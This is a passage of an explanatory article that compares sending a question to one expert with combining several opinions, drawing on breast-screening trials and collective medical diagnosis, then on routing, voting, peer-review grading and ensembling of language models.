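The Dutch radiologists worked blind, meaning that the second did not know what the first had decided. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used English records of 1,119,191 women at 43 centres, where some second readers worked blind and others could see the first decision.

When the second reader can see the first reader's opinion, their errors can become more correlated. The second reader may agree to a recall out of caution, in which case the images skip arbitration. After seeing "normal", the second reader may also look less carefully and miss a cancer that the second reading is supposed to catch.

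When the skin clinic asked a third dermatologist only to settle disagreements, and opinions were independent, the first two disagreed on 32% of images and the clinic was right on 89.6%. If the second doctor copies the first on a quarter of the images, disagreements fall to 24% and accuracy falls to 87.2%. The clinic would record more agreement and pay for fewer third opinions, even though its diagnoses had got worse.

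### A Swedish trial of one reader or two

MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, tested using software to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to standard double reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination's risk. One radiologist read examinations with low or intermediate risk and two read those with high risk, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains.

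Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the trial's main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. An *interval cancer* is one diagnosed between two screenings, after the first found nothing. The detection rates in the table come from an earlier analysis of the same trial, which *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises.

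| Outcome | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group also needed 44.2% less screen reading. If that figure counts individual readings, the software sent about 12% of examinations to a second radiologist.

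The 12% fall in interval cancers was not statistically significant, but the trial met its aim of showing that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse on this measure. The rise in sensitivity was significant, but it came mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. The rates work out to roughly 340 cancers found at screening in the AI group and 264 in the standard group, with about 82 and 93 interval cancers. If interval cancers had not fallen, sensitivity in the AI group would still have been about 78%.

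The AI group had about 65 more diagnosed cancers, although random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of tumours. Some of the difference may be chance. The rest must be cancers not yet found in the standard group, including any that would never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, notes that most of the additional cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The panel takes this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. Later screening rounds could test this interpretation, because cancers missed in the standard group should eventually appear there.

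### Fewer readers, or better-informed ones?

The trial reduced the number of radiologists for most women and also gave the radiologists new information by having the AI mark suspicious findings on the images, as Lund University describes. It tested both changes together against standard double reading, so its results cannot separate the effect of the triage from that of the marks.

The triage explains the lower workload, but probably not the extra cancers found. Removing the second radiologist from nearly nine in ten examinations is very unlikely to have improved detection by itself, unless radiologists with less to read became much more careful. The AI's scores and marks are a more likely cause. In a Korean programme that already used one reader per examination, radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it, with no significant change in recalls. The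 study was not randomised, but the number of readers was the same with and without AI, so the result fits the idea that AI assistance raises detection.

Even much older software could partly replace a second reader. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* describes a 2008 British trial with 28,204 women. A single reader with detection software found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women, and two readers without it found 7.06. However, the single reader recalled 3.9% of the women, while the two readers recalled 3.4%.

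In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists could not see the AI's results, so its opinion stayed separate from theirs. One radiologist plus the AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists (a ratio of 1.04). Most women in the Swedish AI group therefore also got two opinions, one from a radiologist and one from the AI, which the radiologist could use directly. A third group in that trial, with two radiologists reading every examination with AI support, would have shown how many cancers the trial missed by removing the second radiologist.

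A risk score also has to mean the same thing when a programme uses it at new clinics. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography AI at 12 British sites without letting it affect patients' care, the cases differed enough from the earlier ones that the threshold needed recalibrating. In a system like the Swedish one, such a shift would send too many or too few women to two readers.

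### Predicting which patients doctors will disagree about

The Swedish score estimates the risk of cancer, not the chance that a second doctor would disagree with the first. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, trained models to predict disagreement between doctors. The researchers used photographs of the retina that doctors had graded for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The grades run from 1 to 5, and patients with grade 3 or above need to see a specialist. On more than 20% of the images, the doctors' grades disagreed about whether the patient needed to see one.

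If a share $p_l$ of doctors gives grade $l$, the chance that two randomly drawn grades differ is

$$U(p) = 1 - \sum_l p_l^2$$

When two of three doctors give grade 1 and the other gives grade 3, the disagreement $U$ is 44%. Raghu and colleagues trained a model to predict $U$ for a new image directly from the image, instead of taking the obvious approach of training an ordinary classifier and calculating $U$ from its probabilities for the five grades.

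The two methods differ because doctors often know things that the image doesn't show, such as the patient's medical history. Suppose a photograph is equally likely to come from a patient with either of two histories. Every doctor would give grade 1 for one history and grade 3 for the other, so doctors who know the history never disagree. The classifier gets only the photograph, so it gives each grade a 50% probability, and the formula turns this into a 50% chance of disagreement. A model trained on actual disagreements can learn that the chance is zero.

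In general, let $x$ be the image, $o$ everything the doctors see and $p(o)$ the resulting shares of grades. Then the direct model and the classifier aim at different quantities:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[U(p(o)) \mid x\big] \;\le\; U\big(\mathbb{E}[p(o) \mid x]\big)$$

The left side is the direct model's target, the true average disagreement for patients with this image. The right side is the classifier's estimate, which is too high whenever the hidden information would change the doctors' grades. This excess varies between images, so the classifier can also rank them in the wrong order.

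Raghu and colleagues measured how often each method ranked an image with high disagreement above one with low disagreement, where guessing would score 50%. They then used a second set of images, most of them graded by more than ten specialists. Three doctors had also each graded every image in this set on their own, then discussed it until they agreed. They used this set to test whether the models could spot images where the usual grade differs from this more careful diagnosis. The table gives the best version of each method.

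| What the model has to predict | Through a classifier | Directly |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors give different grades | 76.6% | 78.1% |
| Doctors' grades are far apart | 70.6% | 74.8% |
| The majority grade differs from the discussed one | 79.0% | 81.0% |
| The decision to refer differs from the discussed one | 85.5% | 86.2% |

Direct prediction did better in every comparison, though mostly by small margins. Raghu and colleagues also ranked the second set of images by how far the individual grades lay from the grade reached by discussion. The direct models reproduced this ranking about as well as a sample of five doctors' grades did, and the classifiers about as well as a sample of four. Either kind of model could therefore give a clinic a useful warning before it pays for any opinions, and training on disagreement improves the warning about as much as adding a fifth doctor's grade to a sample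 of four.

The experiment did not send the flagged patients to a second doctor, so it doesn't show how many wrong diagnoses the warnings would prevent. Some disagreement between doctors also comes from individual doctors being inconsistent. Raghu and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists reading tuberculosis images disagreed with their colleagues 25% of the time and with their own earlier readings 20% of the time. For images like those, asking the same radiologist to look again might reveal almost as much doubt as asking another.

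### When a group beats its best doctor

In double reading, two opinions and an arbiter beat a typical reader, but beating the best available reader is harder. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) combined independent mammogram readings using several rules, including a majority vote and a *quorum*, where a woman is recalled if a set number of radiologists favor it. The groups caught more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than single radiologists, and even outperformed the best radiologist in the group.

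A 2016 follow-up study led by Ralf Kurvers found limits to this result. According to the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, the team used more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by over 140 doctors. They simulated groups of doctors and chose each group's diagnosis by majority vote or by adopting the most confident member's. The groups beat their best member only if the members were similarly accurate, and did worse than that member if accuracy differed too much.

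The earlier example of two doctors with different levels of confidence shows how this happens. Following the surer one raised accuracy from 80% to 87.5%, because each doctor was right on 95% of the images they were sure about and 65% of the rest. Now replace one of them with a weaker doctor who is also sure about half of the images, but is right on only 75% of those and 55% of the rest. If a coin toss decides whom to follow when both are equally sure, the pair's accuracy is

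$$\tfrac14(95\% + 75\% + 85\% + 60\%) = 78.75\%$$

The four figures are for images where only the better doctor is sure, only the weaker one is sure, both are sure and neither is sure. The weaker doctor helps in the second group, where the better doctor alone would be right only 65% of the time. But tossing a coin when the two are equally sure loses more accuracy than the weaker doctor adds. If the clinic knew who was better and followed that doctor in those cases, the pair would be right 82.5% of the time. A mismatched pair can therefore be useful, but only if the clinic's records are good enough to show which doctor is better.

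Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues (2018), in *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, found the same pattern in images of the lower spine. They used ratings from 13 people who each rated 300 X-rays and 14 who each rated 100 magnetic resonance scans. Combining ratings beat the best rater only when the raters were similarly accurate. They recommend combining ratings when a clinic doesn't know how accurate its raters are, because it can't tell which one to follow.

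### Groups of non-specialists against one specialist

*Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to comparing a well-chosen doctor with a panel on the same cases. It uses 1,572 teaching cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and students read a patient's history and test results and list possible diagnoses. The 2,069 participants worked independently.

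The researchers merged people's lists by giving each person's first diagnosis a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, then adding up the weights for each diagnosis. If one doctor lists pneumonia and then bronchitis, and another lists a blood clot in the lung and then pneumonia, pneumonia scores 1.5, the clot 1 and bronchitis 0.5. A list counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among its top three.

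| Number of people | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 75.0% |
| 5 | 80.3% |
| 9 | 85.6% |

Adding a second doctor helps here, despite the rule that a second vote adds nothing, because a list of three has room for both doctors' first choices. Under these weights both always make the list, so a pair is correct whenever either doctor's first choice is right. The list is useful for deciding which tests to order, but someone still has to pick the right diagnosis from it. On the strictest scoring, with one diagnosis per person and only the group's top answer counted, groups of nine still beat individuals by 19.7 percentage points, so the longer list doesn't explain all of the gain from larger groups.

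On 166 cases, specialists working in their own field, such as cardiologists on heart cases, were right 66.3% of the time. Pairs of people from outside the field were right 77.7% of the time, and groups of nine were right 85.5% of the time.

As a comparison of routing and combining, this result clearly favours combining, even though the matching helped the specialists. The platform assigned cases to specialties partly on the basis of the correct diagnosis, which a real router would not know. But the specialists had very little advantage over individual doctors from other fields, who scored 63.9% on the same cases, only 2.4 points lower, and the difference could easily be chance. A doctor's job title is also a crude basis for routing compared with their record on similar cases. None of these studies trained a router on doctors' past answers and tested it against a panel on the same patients.

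The choice between one expert and a group is closer when the expert is more accurate than the group's members. In *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, experts were significantly more accurate than non-experts, and it took eight non-experts together to match the average expert (68.5% versus 68.4%). If everyone charged the same fee, sending each lesion to one expert would give about the same accuracy for an eighth of the price.

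### Are teaching cases like real patients?

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases may not represent those that doctors see in practice, and that nearly 80% of the participants were trainees or students. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used the same platform for *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. They note that the platform's editors may choose cases for their educational interest, leaving out very hard ones and including too few of the common, straightforward ones. One doctor is usually right about a straightforward case, so extra opinions have little to correct. Zöller and colleagues therefore treat the gains from pooling opinions on these cases as an upper limit on what a clinic could expect.

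Another weakness is that one of the researchers judged by hand whether each answer matched the correct diagnosis. On test cases, two of them agreed well but not perfectly. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* criticises this step and replaces it with automatic matching on 1,333 cases. Zöller and colleagues also matched diagnoses automatically, and again found that accuracy rose with the number of doctors but that each added doctor contributed less.

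*Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues, 2024) tested pooling in a setting closer to a consultation. In the study, 260 general practitioners diagnosed nine written cases, and another 30 examined twelve actors playing patients. The researchers then used a computer to form groups of three to nine doctors. A group's most common diagnosis was much more accurate than the average doctor's, and this advantage grew with group size. Following the most confident doctor improved accuracy only marginally.

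### Doctors and language models on the same panel

Zöller and colleagues also put language models on the panels. They combined 40,762 lists of diagnoses from doctors with lists from five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 2,133 written cases. As in Barnett and colleagues' study, higher-ranked diagnoses counted for more. They also weighted each model by its accuracy on a separate set of cases, but gave all doctors the same weight because many had solved only a few cases. This shortage of records would also have made it hard to train a router.

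The five models combined did better than 85% of the doctors. Most of the models were more accurate than the average doctor, but adding a single doctor to any model still improved its results. Adding one of the two best models to a group of doctors helped more than adding another doctor.

The reason is that doctors and models missed different cases. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists of five in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. A single doctor listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, and a group of five doctors in 55% to 65%. So in at least a tenth of all cases, one doctor could supply the correct diagnosis that the model had missed. The models agreed with one another more than with doctors, especially when the models were wrong, so adding another model helped less than its accuracy alone would suggest.

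These results look better than those of the earlier clinical studies, in which doctors saw the AI's answer before making their final decision. Here the doctors and models answered separately, and a formula merged their lists. That kept the opinions independent, and doctors didn't have to judge when the AI was wrong. But a merged list could also contain suggestions from both doctors and models, which makes improvement easier.

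The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are far stronger. They leave fewer missed diagnoses for doctors to supply, so the gain from adding doctors is probably smaller now. Whether doctors still add anything depends on whether they can solve the cases that newer models miss, and whether the merging rule gives them enough weight on those cases without letting them overturn right answers elsewhere.

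As a cheaper design for future work, Zöller and colleagues suggest asking one doctor and a group of models, then calling a second doctor only if the doctor and the models disagree or the doctor is unsure. Their data give some support for stopping when the doctor and the models agree, because when a doctor and a model were both wrong, they seldom chose the same wrong diagnosis. A shared answer is therefore good evidence that both are right, though it would be weaker evidence if the doctor had seen the models' answer first.

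## Does selecting or pooling work better for language models?

Like the clinic, a developer with access to several language models can send each question to one model or ask several and combine their answers. But models answer within seconds or minutes, their fees vary enormously, and the same model can try a question again. Because a model usually picks its words partly at random, a second attempt may give a different answer. The developer therefore has a third option besides routing and mixing, which is to combine several answers from one model.

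Stronger models have since replaced most of those in the tests below, so the comparisons between designs are more informative than the scores themselves.

### Routers against the best single model

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) tested ten routing methods on about 400,000 recorded answers from 33 models to questions from 21 datasets. The models were split into two pools, one of 20 small open models and one of 13 flagships, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers trained routers on 70% of the questions and tested them on the rest.

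| Who answers | 20 small models | 13 flagships |
|---|---|---|
| A model chosen at random | 48.8% | 53.5% |
| Best single model for everything | 68.0% | 66.0% |
| Best router | 71.9% | 68.6% |
| Best single model for each dataset | 73.1% | 69.2% |
| Hindsight oracle | 91.6% | 85.7% |

The best router in both pools, Avengers, is also one of the simplest. It sorts past questions into 64 groups of similar ones and sends each new question to the model that did best on its group. Of four routers with more elaborate methods, three scored between 70.3% and 71.9% in the small-model pool, and the fourth, RouterDC, scored 61.3%, well below the best small model alone.

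OpenRouter, a commercial service, did worst among the flagships. On the nine datasets it could attempt, it averaged 49.7%, compared with 65.6% for GPT-5 and 55.0% for a random choice among the 13 flagships. OpenRouter chose from its own, larger pool of models, but that pool included GPT-5.

The good routers score slightly lower than a rule based only on which dataset a question comes from. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that routers mostly learn to recognise broad subjects, and the flagship results support this. About 70% of Avengers' net gain over GPT-5 comes from one dataset of software repairs, where GPT-5 solved 17% of the problems and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 35%. A developer could get most of that gain with a single rule for bug reports.

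At its most accurate settings, Avengers cost about as much as GPT-5. With other settings, it matched GPT-5's accuracy and cost up to 31.7% less.

### How much of the gap could a router close?

The best router trailed the hindsight oracle by about 20 percentage points on the small models and 17 on the flagships. Much of the gap comes from questions that few models can answer. For 410 test questions (11.9%), only one to three of the 20 small models were right. Avengers picked a correct model for 24.6% of these questions, while picking at random would succeed at most 15% of the time. The questions it missed in this group make up 9% of the whole test.

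But a lone correct answer may be a lucky guess, and Chen's example of ten weak models showed that guesses alone can raise the oracle's score far above any router's. The gap is widest on some tests where a model can guess. On GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, the best small model scored 59.3% and the oracle 97.0%. On AIME, a mathematics competition where the answer can be any whole number up to 999, the scores were 78.9% and 87.8%.

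Guessing can't explain all of the oracle's lead. On LiveCodeBench, where a model has to write a working program, the oracle still beat the best small model by 12 points. That lead probably reflects both real differences in skill and models that solve a problem on one attempt but fail on the next. The benchmark records only one answer per model and question, so we can't tell how much each contributes. Chen's best-router accuracy, which requires knowing each model's *chance* of success, would be a fairer target than the oracle.

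Routers may also miss information that the question does contain. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Lookahead Routing for Large Language Models*, found that a router chose better when it was given the candidate models' answers. Generating all those answers would defeat the purpose of routing, so they trained a small model to predict hidden features of each answer from the question. It was trained to reconstruct the real answers, but the finished router chooses a model without generating any of them. In October 2025, it beat earlier routers by an average of 7.7% across seven benchmarks. It still can't predict when a model will guess correctly by luck, because it predicts only from the question.

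Li, Zhang and colleagues found that enlarging the pool helped less and less. The oracle's score rose quickly as the pool grew from very small to moderate, then flattened. A few models with high average accuracy beat a larger random selection. Adding a model never lowers the oracle's score, even if the model only guesses, so a real router probably gains even less from a large pool.

### Voting, and models that share mistakes

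Voting works when a program can count matching answers, such as option letters or numbers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (October 2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. A plain vote took 15 calls per question and was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for the average model. But four of the models did better than the vote on their own, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5% with one call per question.

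Manrique and colleagues blame shared mistakes. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. As in the CIFAR-10 simulations, a correct minority can win a vote only if the wrong answers are split among different options.

Unequal skill also hurt this panel, because the plain vote counted all members equally even though their accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. A weighted vote, or a vote among the four strongest, would have been a better test of whether pooling can help. Routing by area of law would have offered little benefit, since the same models tended to lead in every area.

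Kim, Garg and colleagues measured shared mistakes on a much larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (June 2025). They examined the questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

These figures measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. For a yes-or-no question, the rate would always be 100%. The figures are therefore most useful for predicting whether wrong votes on a multiple-choice test will go to the same answer.

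Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often when wrong. More accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. In a vote, they would be practically the same expert, although nobody had publicly described a connection between them. A developer who picks the two or three most accurate models may therefore get less independent evidence than they would expect from models made by different companies.

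Some apparent shared mistakes come from faults in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in a benchmark of about 12,000 that all 37 models in the study answered incorrectly. On one, all 37 gave the same "wrong" answer, and on six more, 36 did. The paper attributes some of this agreement to flawed questions. The Colombian test had similar problems on a smaller scale, because two of its ten hardest questions depended on a document that the models never received.

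### Choosing among finished answers

A program can't count votes for essays, because no two are identical. It can instead have models grade the finished answers and return the one with the highest grade. *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025) organises the grading like scientific peer review. In its December 2025 test, four small models each answered every question and then graded all four answers, including their own.

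Each judge reads the answers three at a time, in both orders, because models tend to favour whatever comes first or last. With four answers, each judge makes eight grading calls. Four judges make 32, and generating the four answers brings the total to 36 calls per question. The system averages the grades and returns the answer with the highest score.

| Who answers | Calls | Trivia | School maths | Harder maths | Instructions | Average |
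|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, best overall | 1 | 62.5 | 91.5 | 69.3 | 27.6 | 62.7 |
| Best model for each test | 1 | 75.3 | 91.5 | 69.3 | 27.6 | 65.9 |
| Four answers, Llama-3.1-8B as only judge | 12 | 76.5 | 90.8 | 68.8 | 29.6 | 66.4 |
| Four answers, four judges | 36 | 76.9 | 92.7 | 69.5 | 30.4 | 67.4 |

Peer review beats the best single model by 4.7 points. Llama-3.1-8B is much better at trivia than Qwen2.5-7B, and a router that sent Llama only the trivia questions would gain 3.2 of those points with one call per question. Peer review needs 35 more calls per question to gain the other 1.5 points. A version of peer review that weights the judges by their estimated reliability scores 67.8 with the same number of calls.

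The number of calls is only a rough measure of cost here, since a grading call may produce little more than a few numbers. Using fewer judges also keeps most of the extra accuracy. The single-judge version is one point less accurate than the full version and makes a third as many calls.

### Merging drafts, and whether the drafts need different authors

A third way to pool text is to have one model read several drafts and write a new answer. This design, called *Mixture-of-Agents*, can combine the good parts of different drafts, but it can also fail if the merging model relies on a bad one.

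Supporters of the design expected different models to contribute different strengths. Li, Lin and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (February 2025) by replacing the six models that wrote the drafts with six attempts from the best of them, WizardLM-2-8x22B, a version they call *Self-MoA*. Both versions used seven calls, six for the drafts and one for the same merging model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4-based judge compares answers with reference answers, Self-MoA won 65.7% of comparisons, the mixed team 59.1%, and WizardLM alone 53.1%.

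The mixed team had more variety but worse drafts. Its members' own win rates ranged from 25.4% to 53.1%. In further experiments with many different teams, both the drafts' average quality and their variety improved the merged answer, but the effect of quality was 1.4 to 3.2 times as strong.

Mixing models should work best when each has a different speciality, so the researchers also combined a general model, a coding model and a mathematics model. They tested 13 mixtures on general knowledge, code and mathematics. The same general model merged the outputs in every seven-call row of this table.

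| Who answers | Calls | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Coding model, best overall | 1 | 54.7% |
| Six drafts from the coding model | 7 | 59.7% |
| Best of the 13 mixtures | 7 | 60.0% |
| Best model for each task | 1 | 61.7% |
| Six drafts from the best model for each task | 7 | 62.7% |

The best mixture beats repeated drafts from the coding model by only 0.35 points when the type of question is unknown. When the type is known, one call to the right specialist beats all 13 mixtures. Combining six drafts from that specialist does slightly better still, so routing and pooling work well together here.

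The table assumes that the router always identifies the type of task correctly. This is fairly easy when the choice is between code, mathematics and general knowledge, and the routers in *LLMRouterBench* came close to doing it with a wider range of subjects. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the mixtures, though, because a merging model that is weak at mathematics may not pick out the best mathematical draft.

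Li, Lin and colleagues also found a case where mixing models helped. After merging 30 drafts from one model, they added drafts from another of about equal skill, and accuracy rose by around 2 points. Adding drafts from a weaker model instead lowered accuracy by more than 1.5 points.

A later reply, *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (May 2026), selects drafts that complement one another instead of using every model. Over four tests, mixing all the models averaged 60.2%, the selected drafts 62.9%, and drafts from the best model alone 63.0%. The selected drafts and the best model's drafts each beat the other on two tests. Selection made up for the loss from mixing all the models, but it didn't give drafts from different models a consistent advantage over drafts from the best one.

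### Averaging models at every step

Models can also be combined while they write. A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it assigns a probability to each possible next token and usually draws one at random. A conventional ensemble averages these probabilities across models before drawing, so every model has to run at every step.

Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models*, showed in May 2026 that one model per step is enough. If model $i$ has weight $\lambda_i$ and gives token $y$ the probability $M_i(y)$, the averaged probability is

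$$P(y) = \sum_i \lambda_i M_i(y)$$

Picking one model at random, with the weights as the probabilities, and drawing the token from that model alone is equivalent to drawing the token from the weighted average of the models' distributions. Either way, the probability of $y$ is each model's weight times the probability that it produces $y$, added up over the models. If one model gives "benign" a probability of 90% and another gives it 30%, both methods produce "benign" 60% of the time with equal weights.

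Random switching takes less computation than a conventional ensemble. With two models, it produced 58 tokens per second, compared with 33 for the ensemble and 64 for a single model. Across the main tests, it was 1.78 to 2.68 times as fast as running the models one after another. A newly picked model first has to process the tokens that the other models generated, but it can do so in one pass. The developer still has to keep every model loaded.

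This shortcut does not improve accuracy the way a vote does. Suppose three models answer a question with a single token, and each gives the right answer a probability of 80%. The average is also 80%, so a draw from it is right 80% of the time. A vote of three separate answers with independent errors would be right 89.6% of the time, as it was for the dermatologists. The vote is more accurate because it discards minority answers, which a random draw reproduces as often as the models would give them. Always choosing the most probable token of the average would also discard minority answers, but finding that token requires running every model, so the system would no longer save computation.

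Results can differ for longer answers, because one model may continue a solution correctly at a point where another would have made a mistake. On school mathematics problems, two small models scored 79.8% and 79.4% alone and 83.0% with random switching. On a general-knowledge test where one model was much weaker, the pair scored about a point below the better one. Fu and colleagues report each result using the best weights they tried, which favours the ensembles.

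### Sampling until the answers agree

When one model answers a question repeatedly, the number of attempts doesn't have to be fixed in advance. *Best-of-∞* (September 2025) describes a system that keeps asking for answers until the leading one is unlikely to be overtaken, much as Wald's sequential test stops when the evidence is strong enough. This cut the computation for majority voting by a factor of two to five, though getting close to the accuracy of an unlimited vote still usually took around 80 samples per question.

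Agreement among one model's attempts shows the answer that model tends to give, which may be wrong. If a model makes the same mistake on nearly every attempt, its attempts will agree quickly, and the system will stop early with a wrong answer.

Another model's answers can correct such a fixed mistake. In the limit of unlimited samples, the best weighted mixture in *Best-of-∞* solved 93.3% of problems and the best single model solved 90.0%. If the test was one year's AIME, which has 30 problems, that difference is a single problem. When weights learned from the 2024 competition were applied to the 2025 one, 106 of 165 three-model mixtures matched or beat their strongest member. The other 59, more than a third, did worse than that member alone.

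### Routing first, then asking for more

A hybrid system can send a question to one model and then, depending on the answer, send it to another. FrugalGPT, one of the older methods in *LLMRouterBench*, sends each question to a cheap model first and then to GPT-5 if the answer looks poor. In the January 2026 tests, it cost about half as much as GPT-5 alone but scored 59.7%, compared with GPT-5's 66.0%.

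Tekin and Liu (2026), in *Alliance of Stochastic Routing and Reinforcement Fusion for Multi-Model Reasoning*, built a more ambitious version for questions about images. Their router ranks 11 models and asks the first for an answer and its reasons. A separately trained *fusion model* reads the reply and either writes a final answer or requests the next model's opinion, up to a limit of three. These are average scores over four tests from October 2026, in the setting without earlier training data:

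| Who answers | Models asked | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Router's first choice | 1 | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, best overall | 1 | 66.6% |
| Plain vote of the router's top three | 3 | 67.5% |
| Router with fusion model | 1 to 3, plus the fusion model | 69.7% |
| Hindsight oracle | | 87.1% |

The router did worse than always using Qwen3-VL-8B, but voting among the router's top three choices did better. The fusion model scored 2.2 points higher than voting. Some of that gain may have little to do with combining experts, because the fusion model is a capable model with extra training and can answer correctly even when all the models it consulted were wrong. Testing the fusion model alone would have shown how much the other models contribute. The gain also depended on the training method, since the same design averaged only 65.2% when trained differently.

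Tekin and Liu compared routing and pooling on the same models but not at the same cost. Asking three models costs more than asking one, and the fusion model adds more calls. The number of calls can also be a poor guide to cost. Running *LLMRouterBench*'s flagship questions once through all 13 models cost \$2,272, including \$416 for GPT-5. A developer could therefore have bought five GPT-5 answers to each question for less than one answer from every model. To justify its price, a panel of all 13 would have to beat a vote of five GPT-5 answers as well as a single one.

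Pooling can also be slower than selecting. *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (November 2026), a study of models that read images, points out that a mixed panel can run in parallel with enough hardware but has to wait for its slowest member. In the January 2026 tests of customer-service tasks, two flagship models with similar accuracy and cost took about 32 and 262 seconds. A panel containing both would take at least 262 seconds, while a router could send urgent questions to the faster one.
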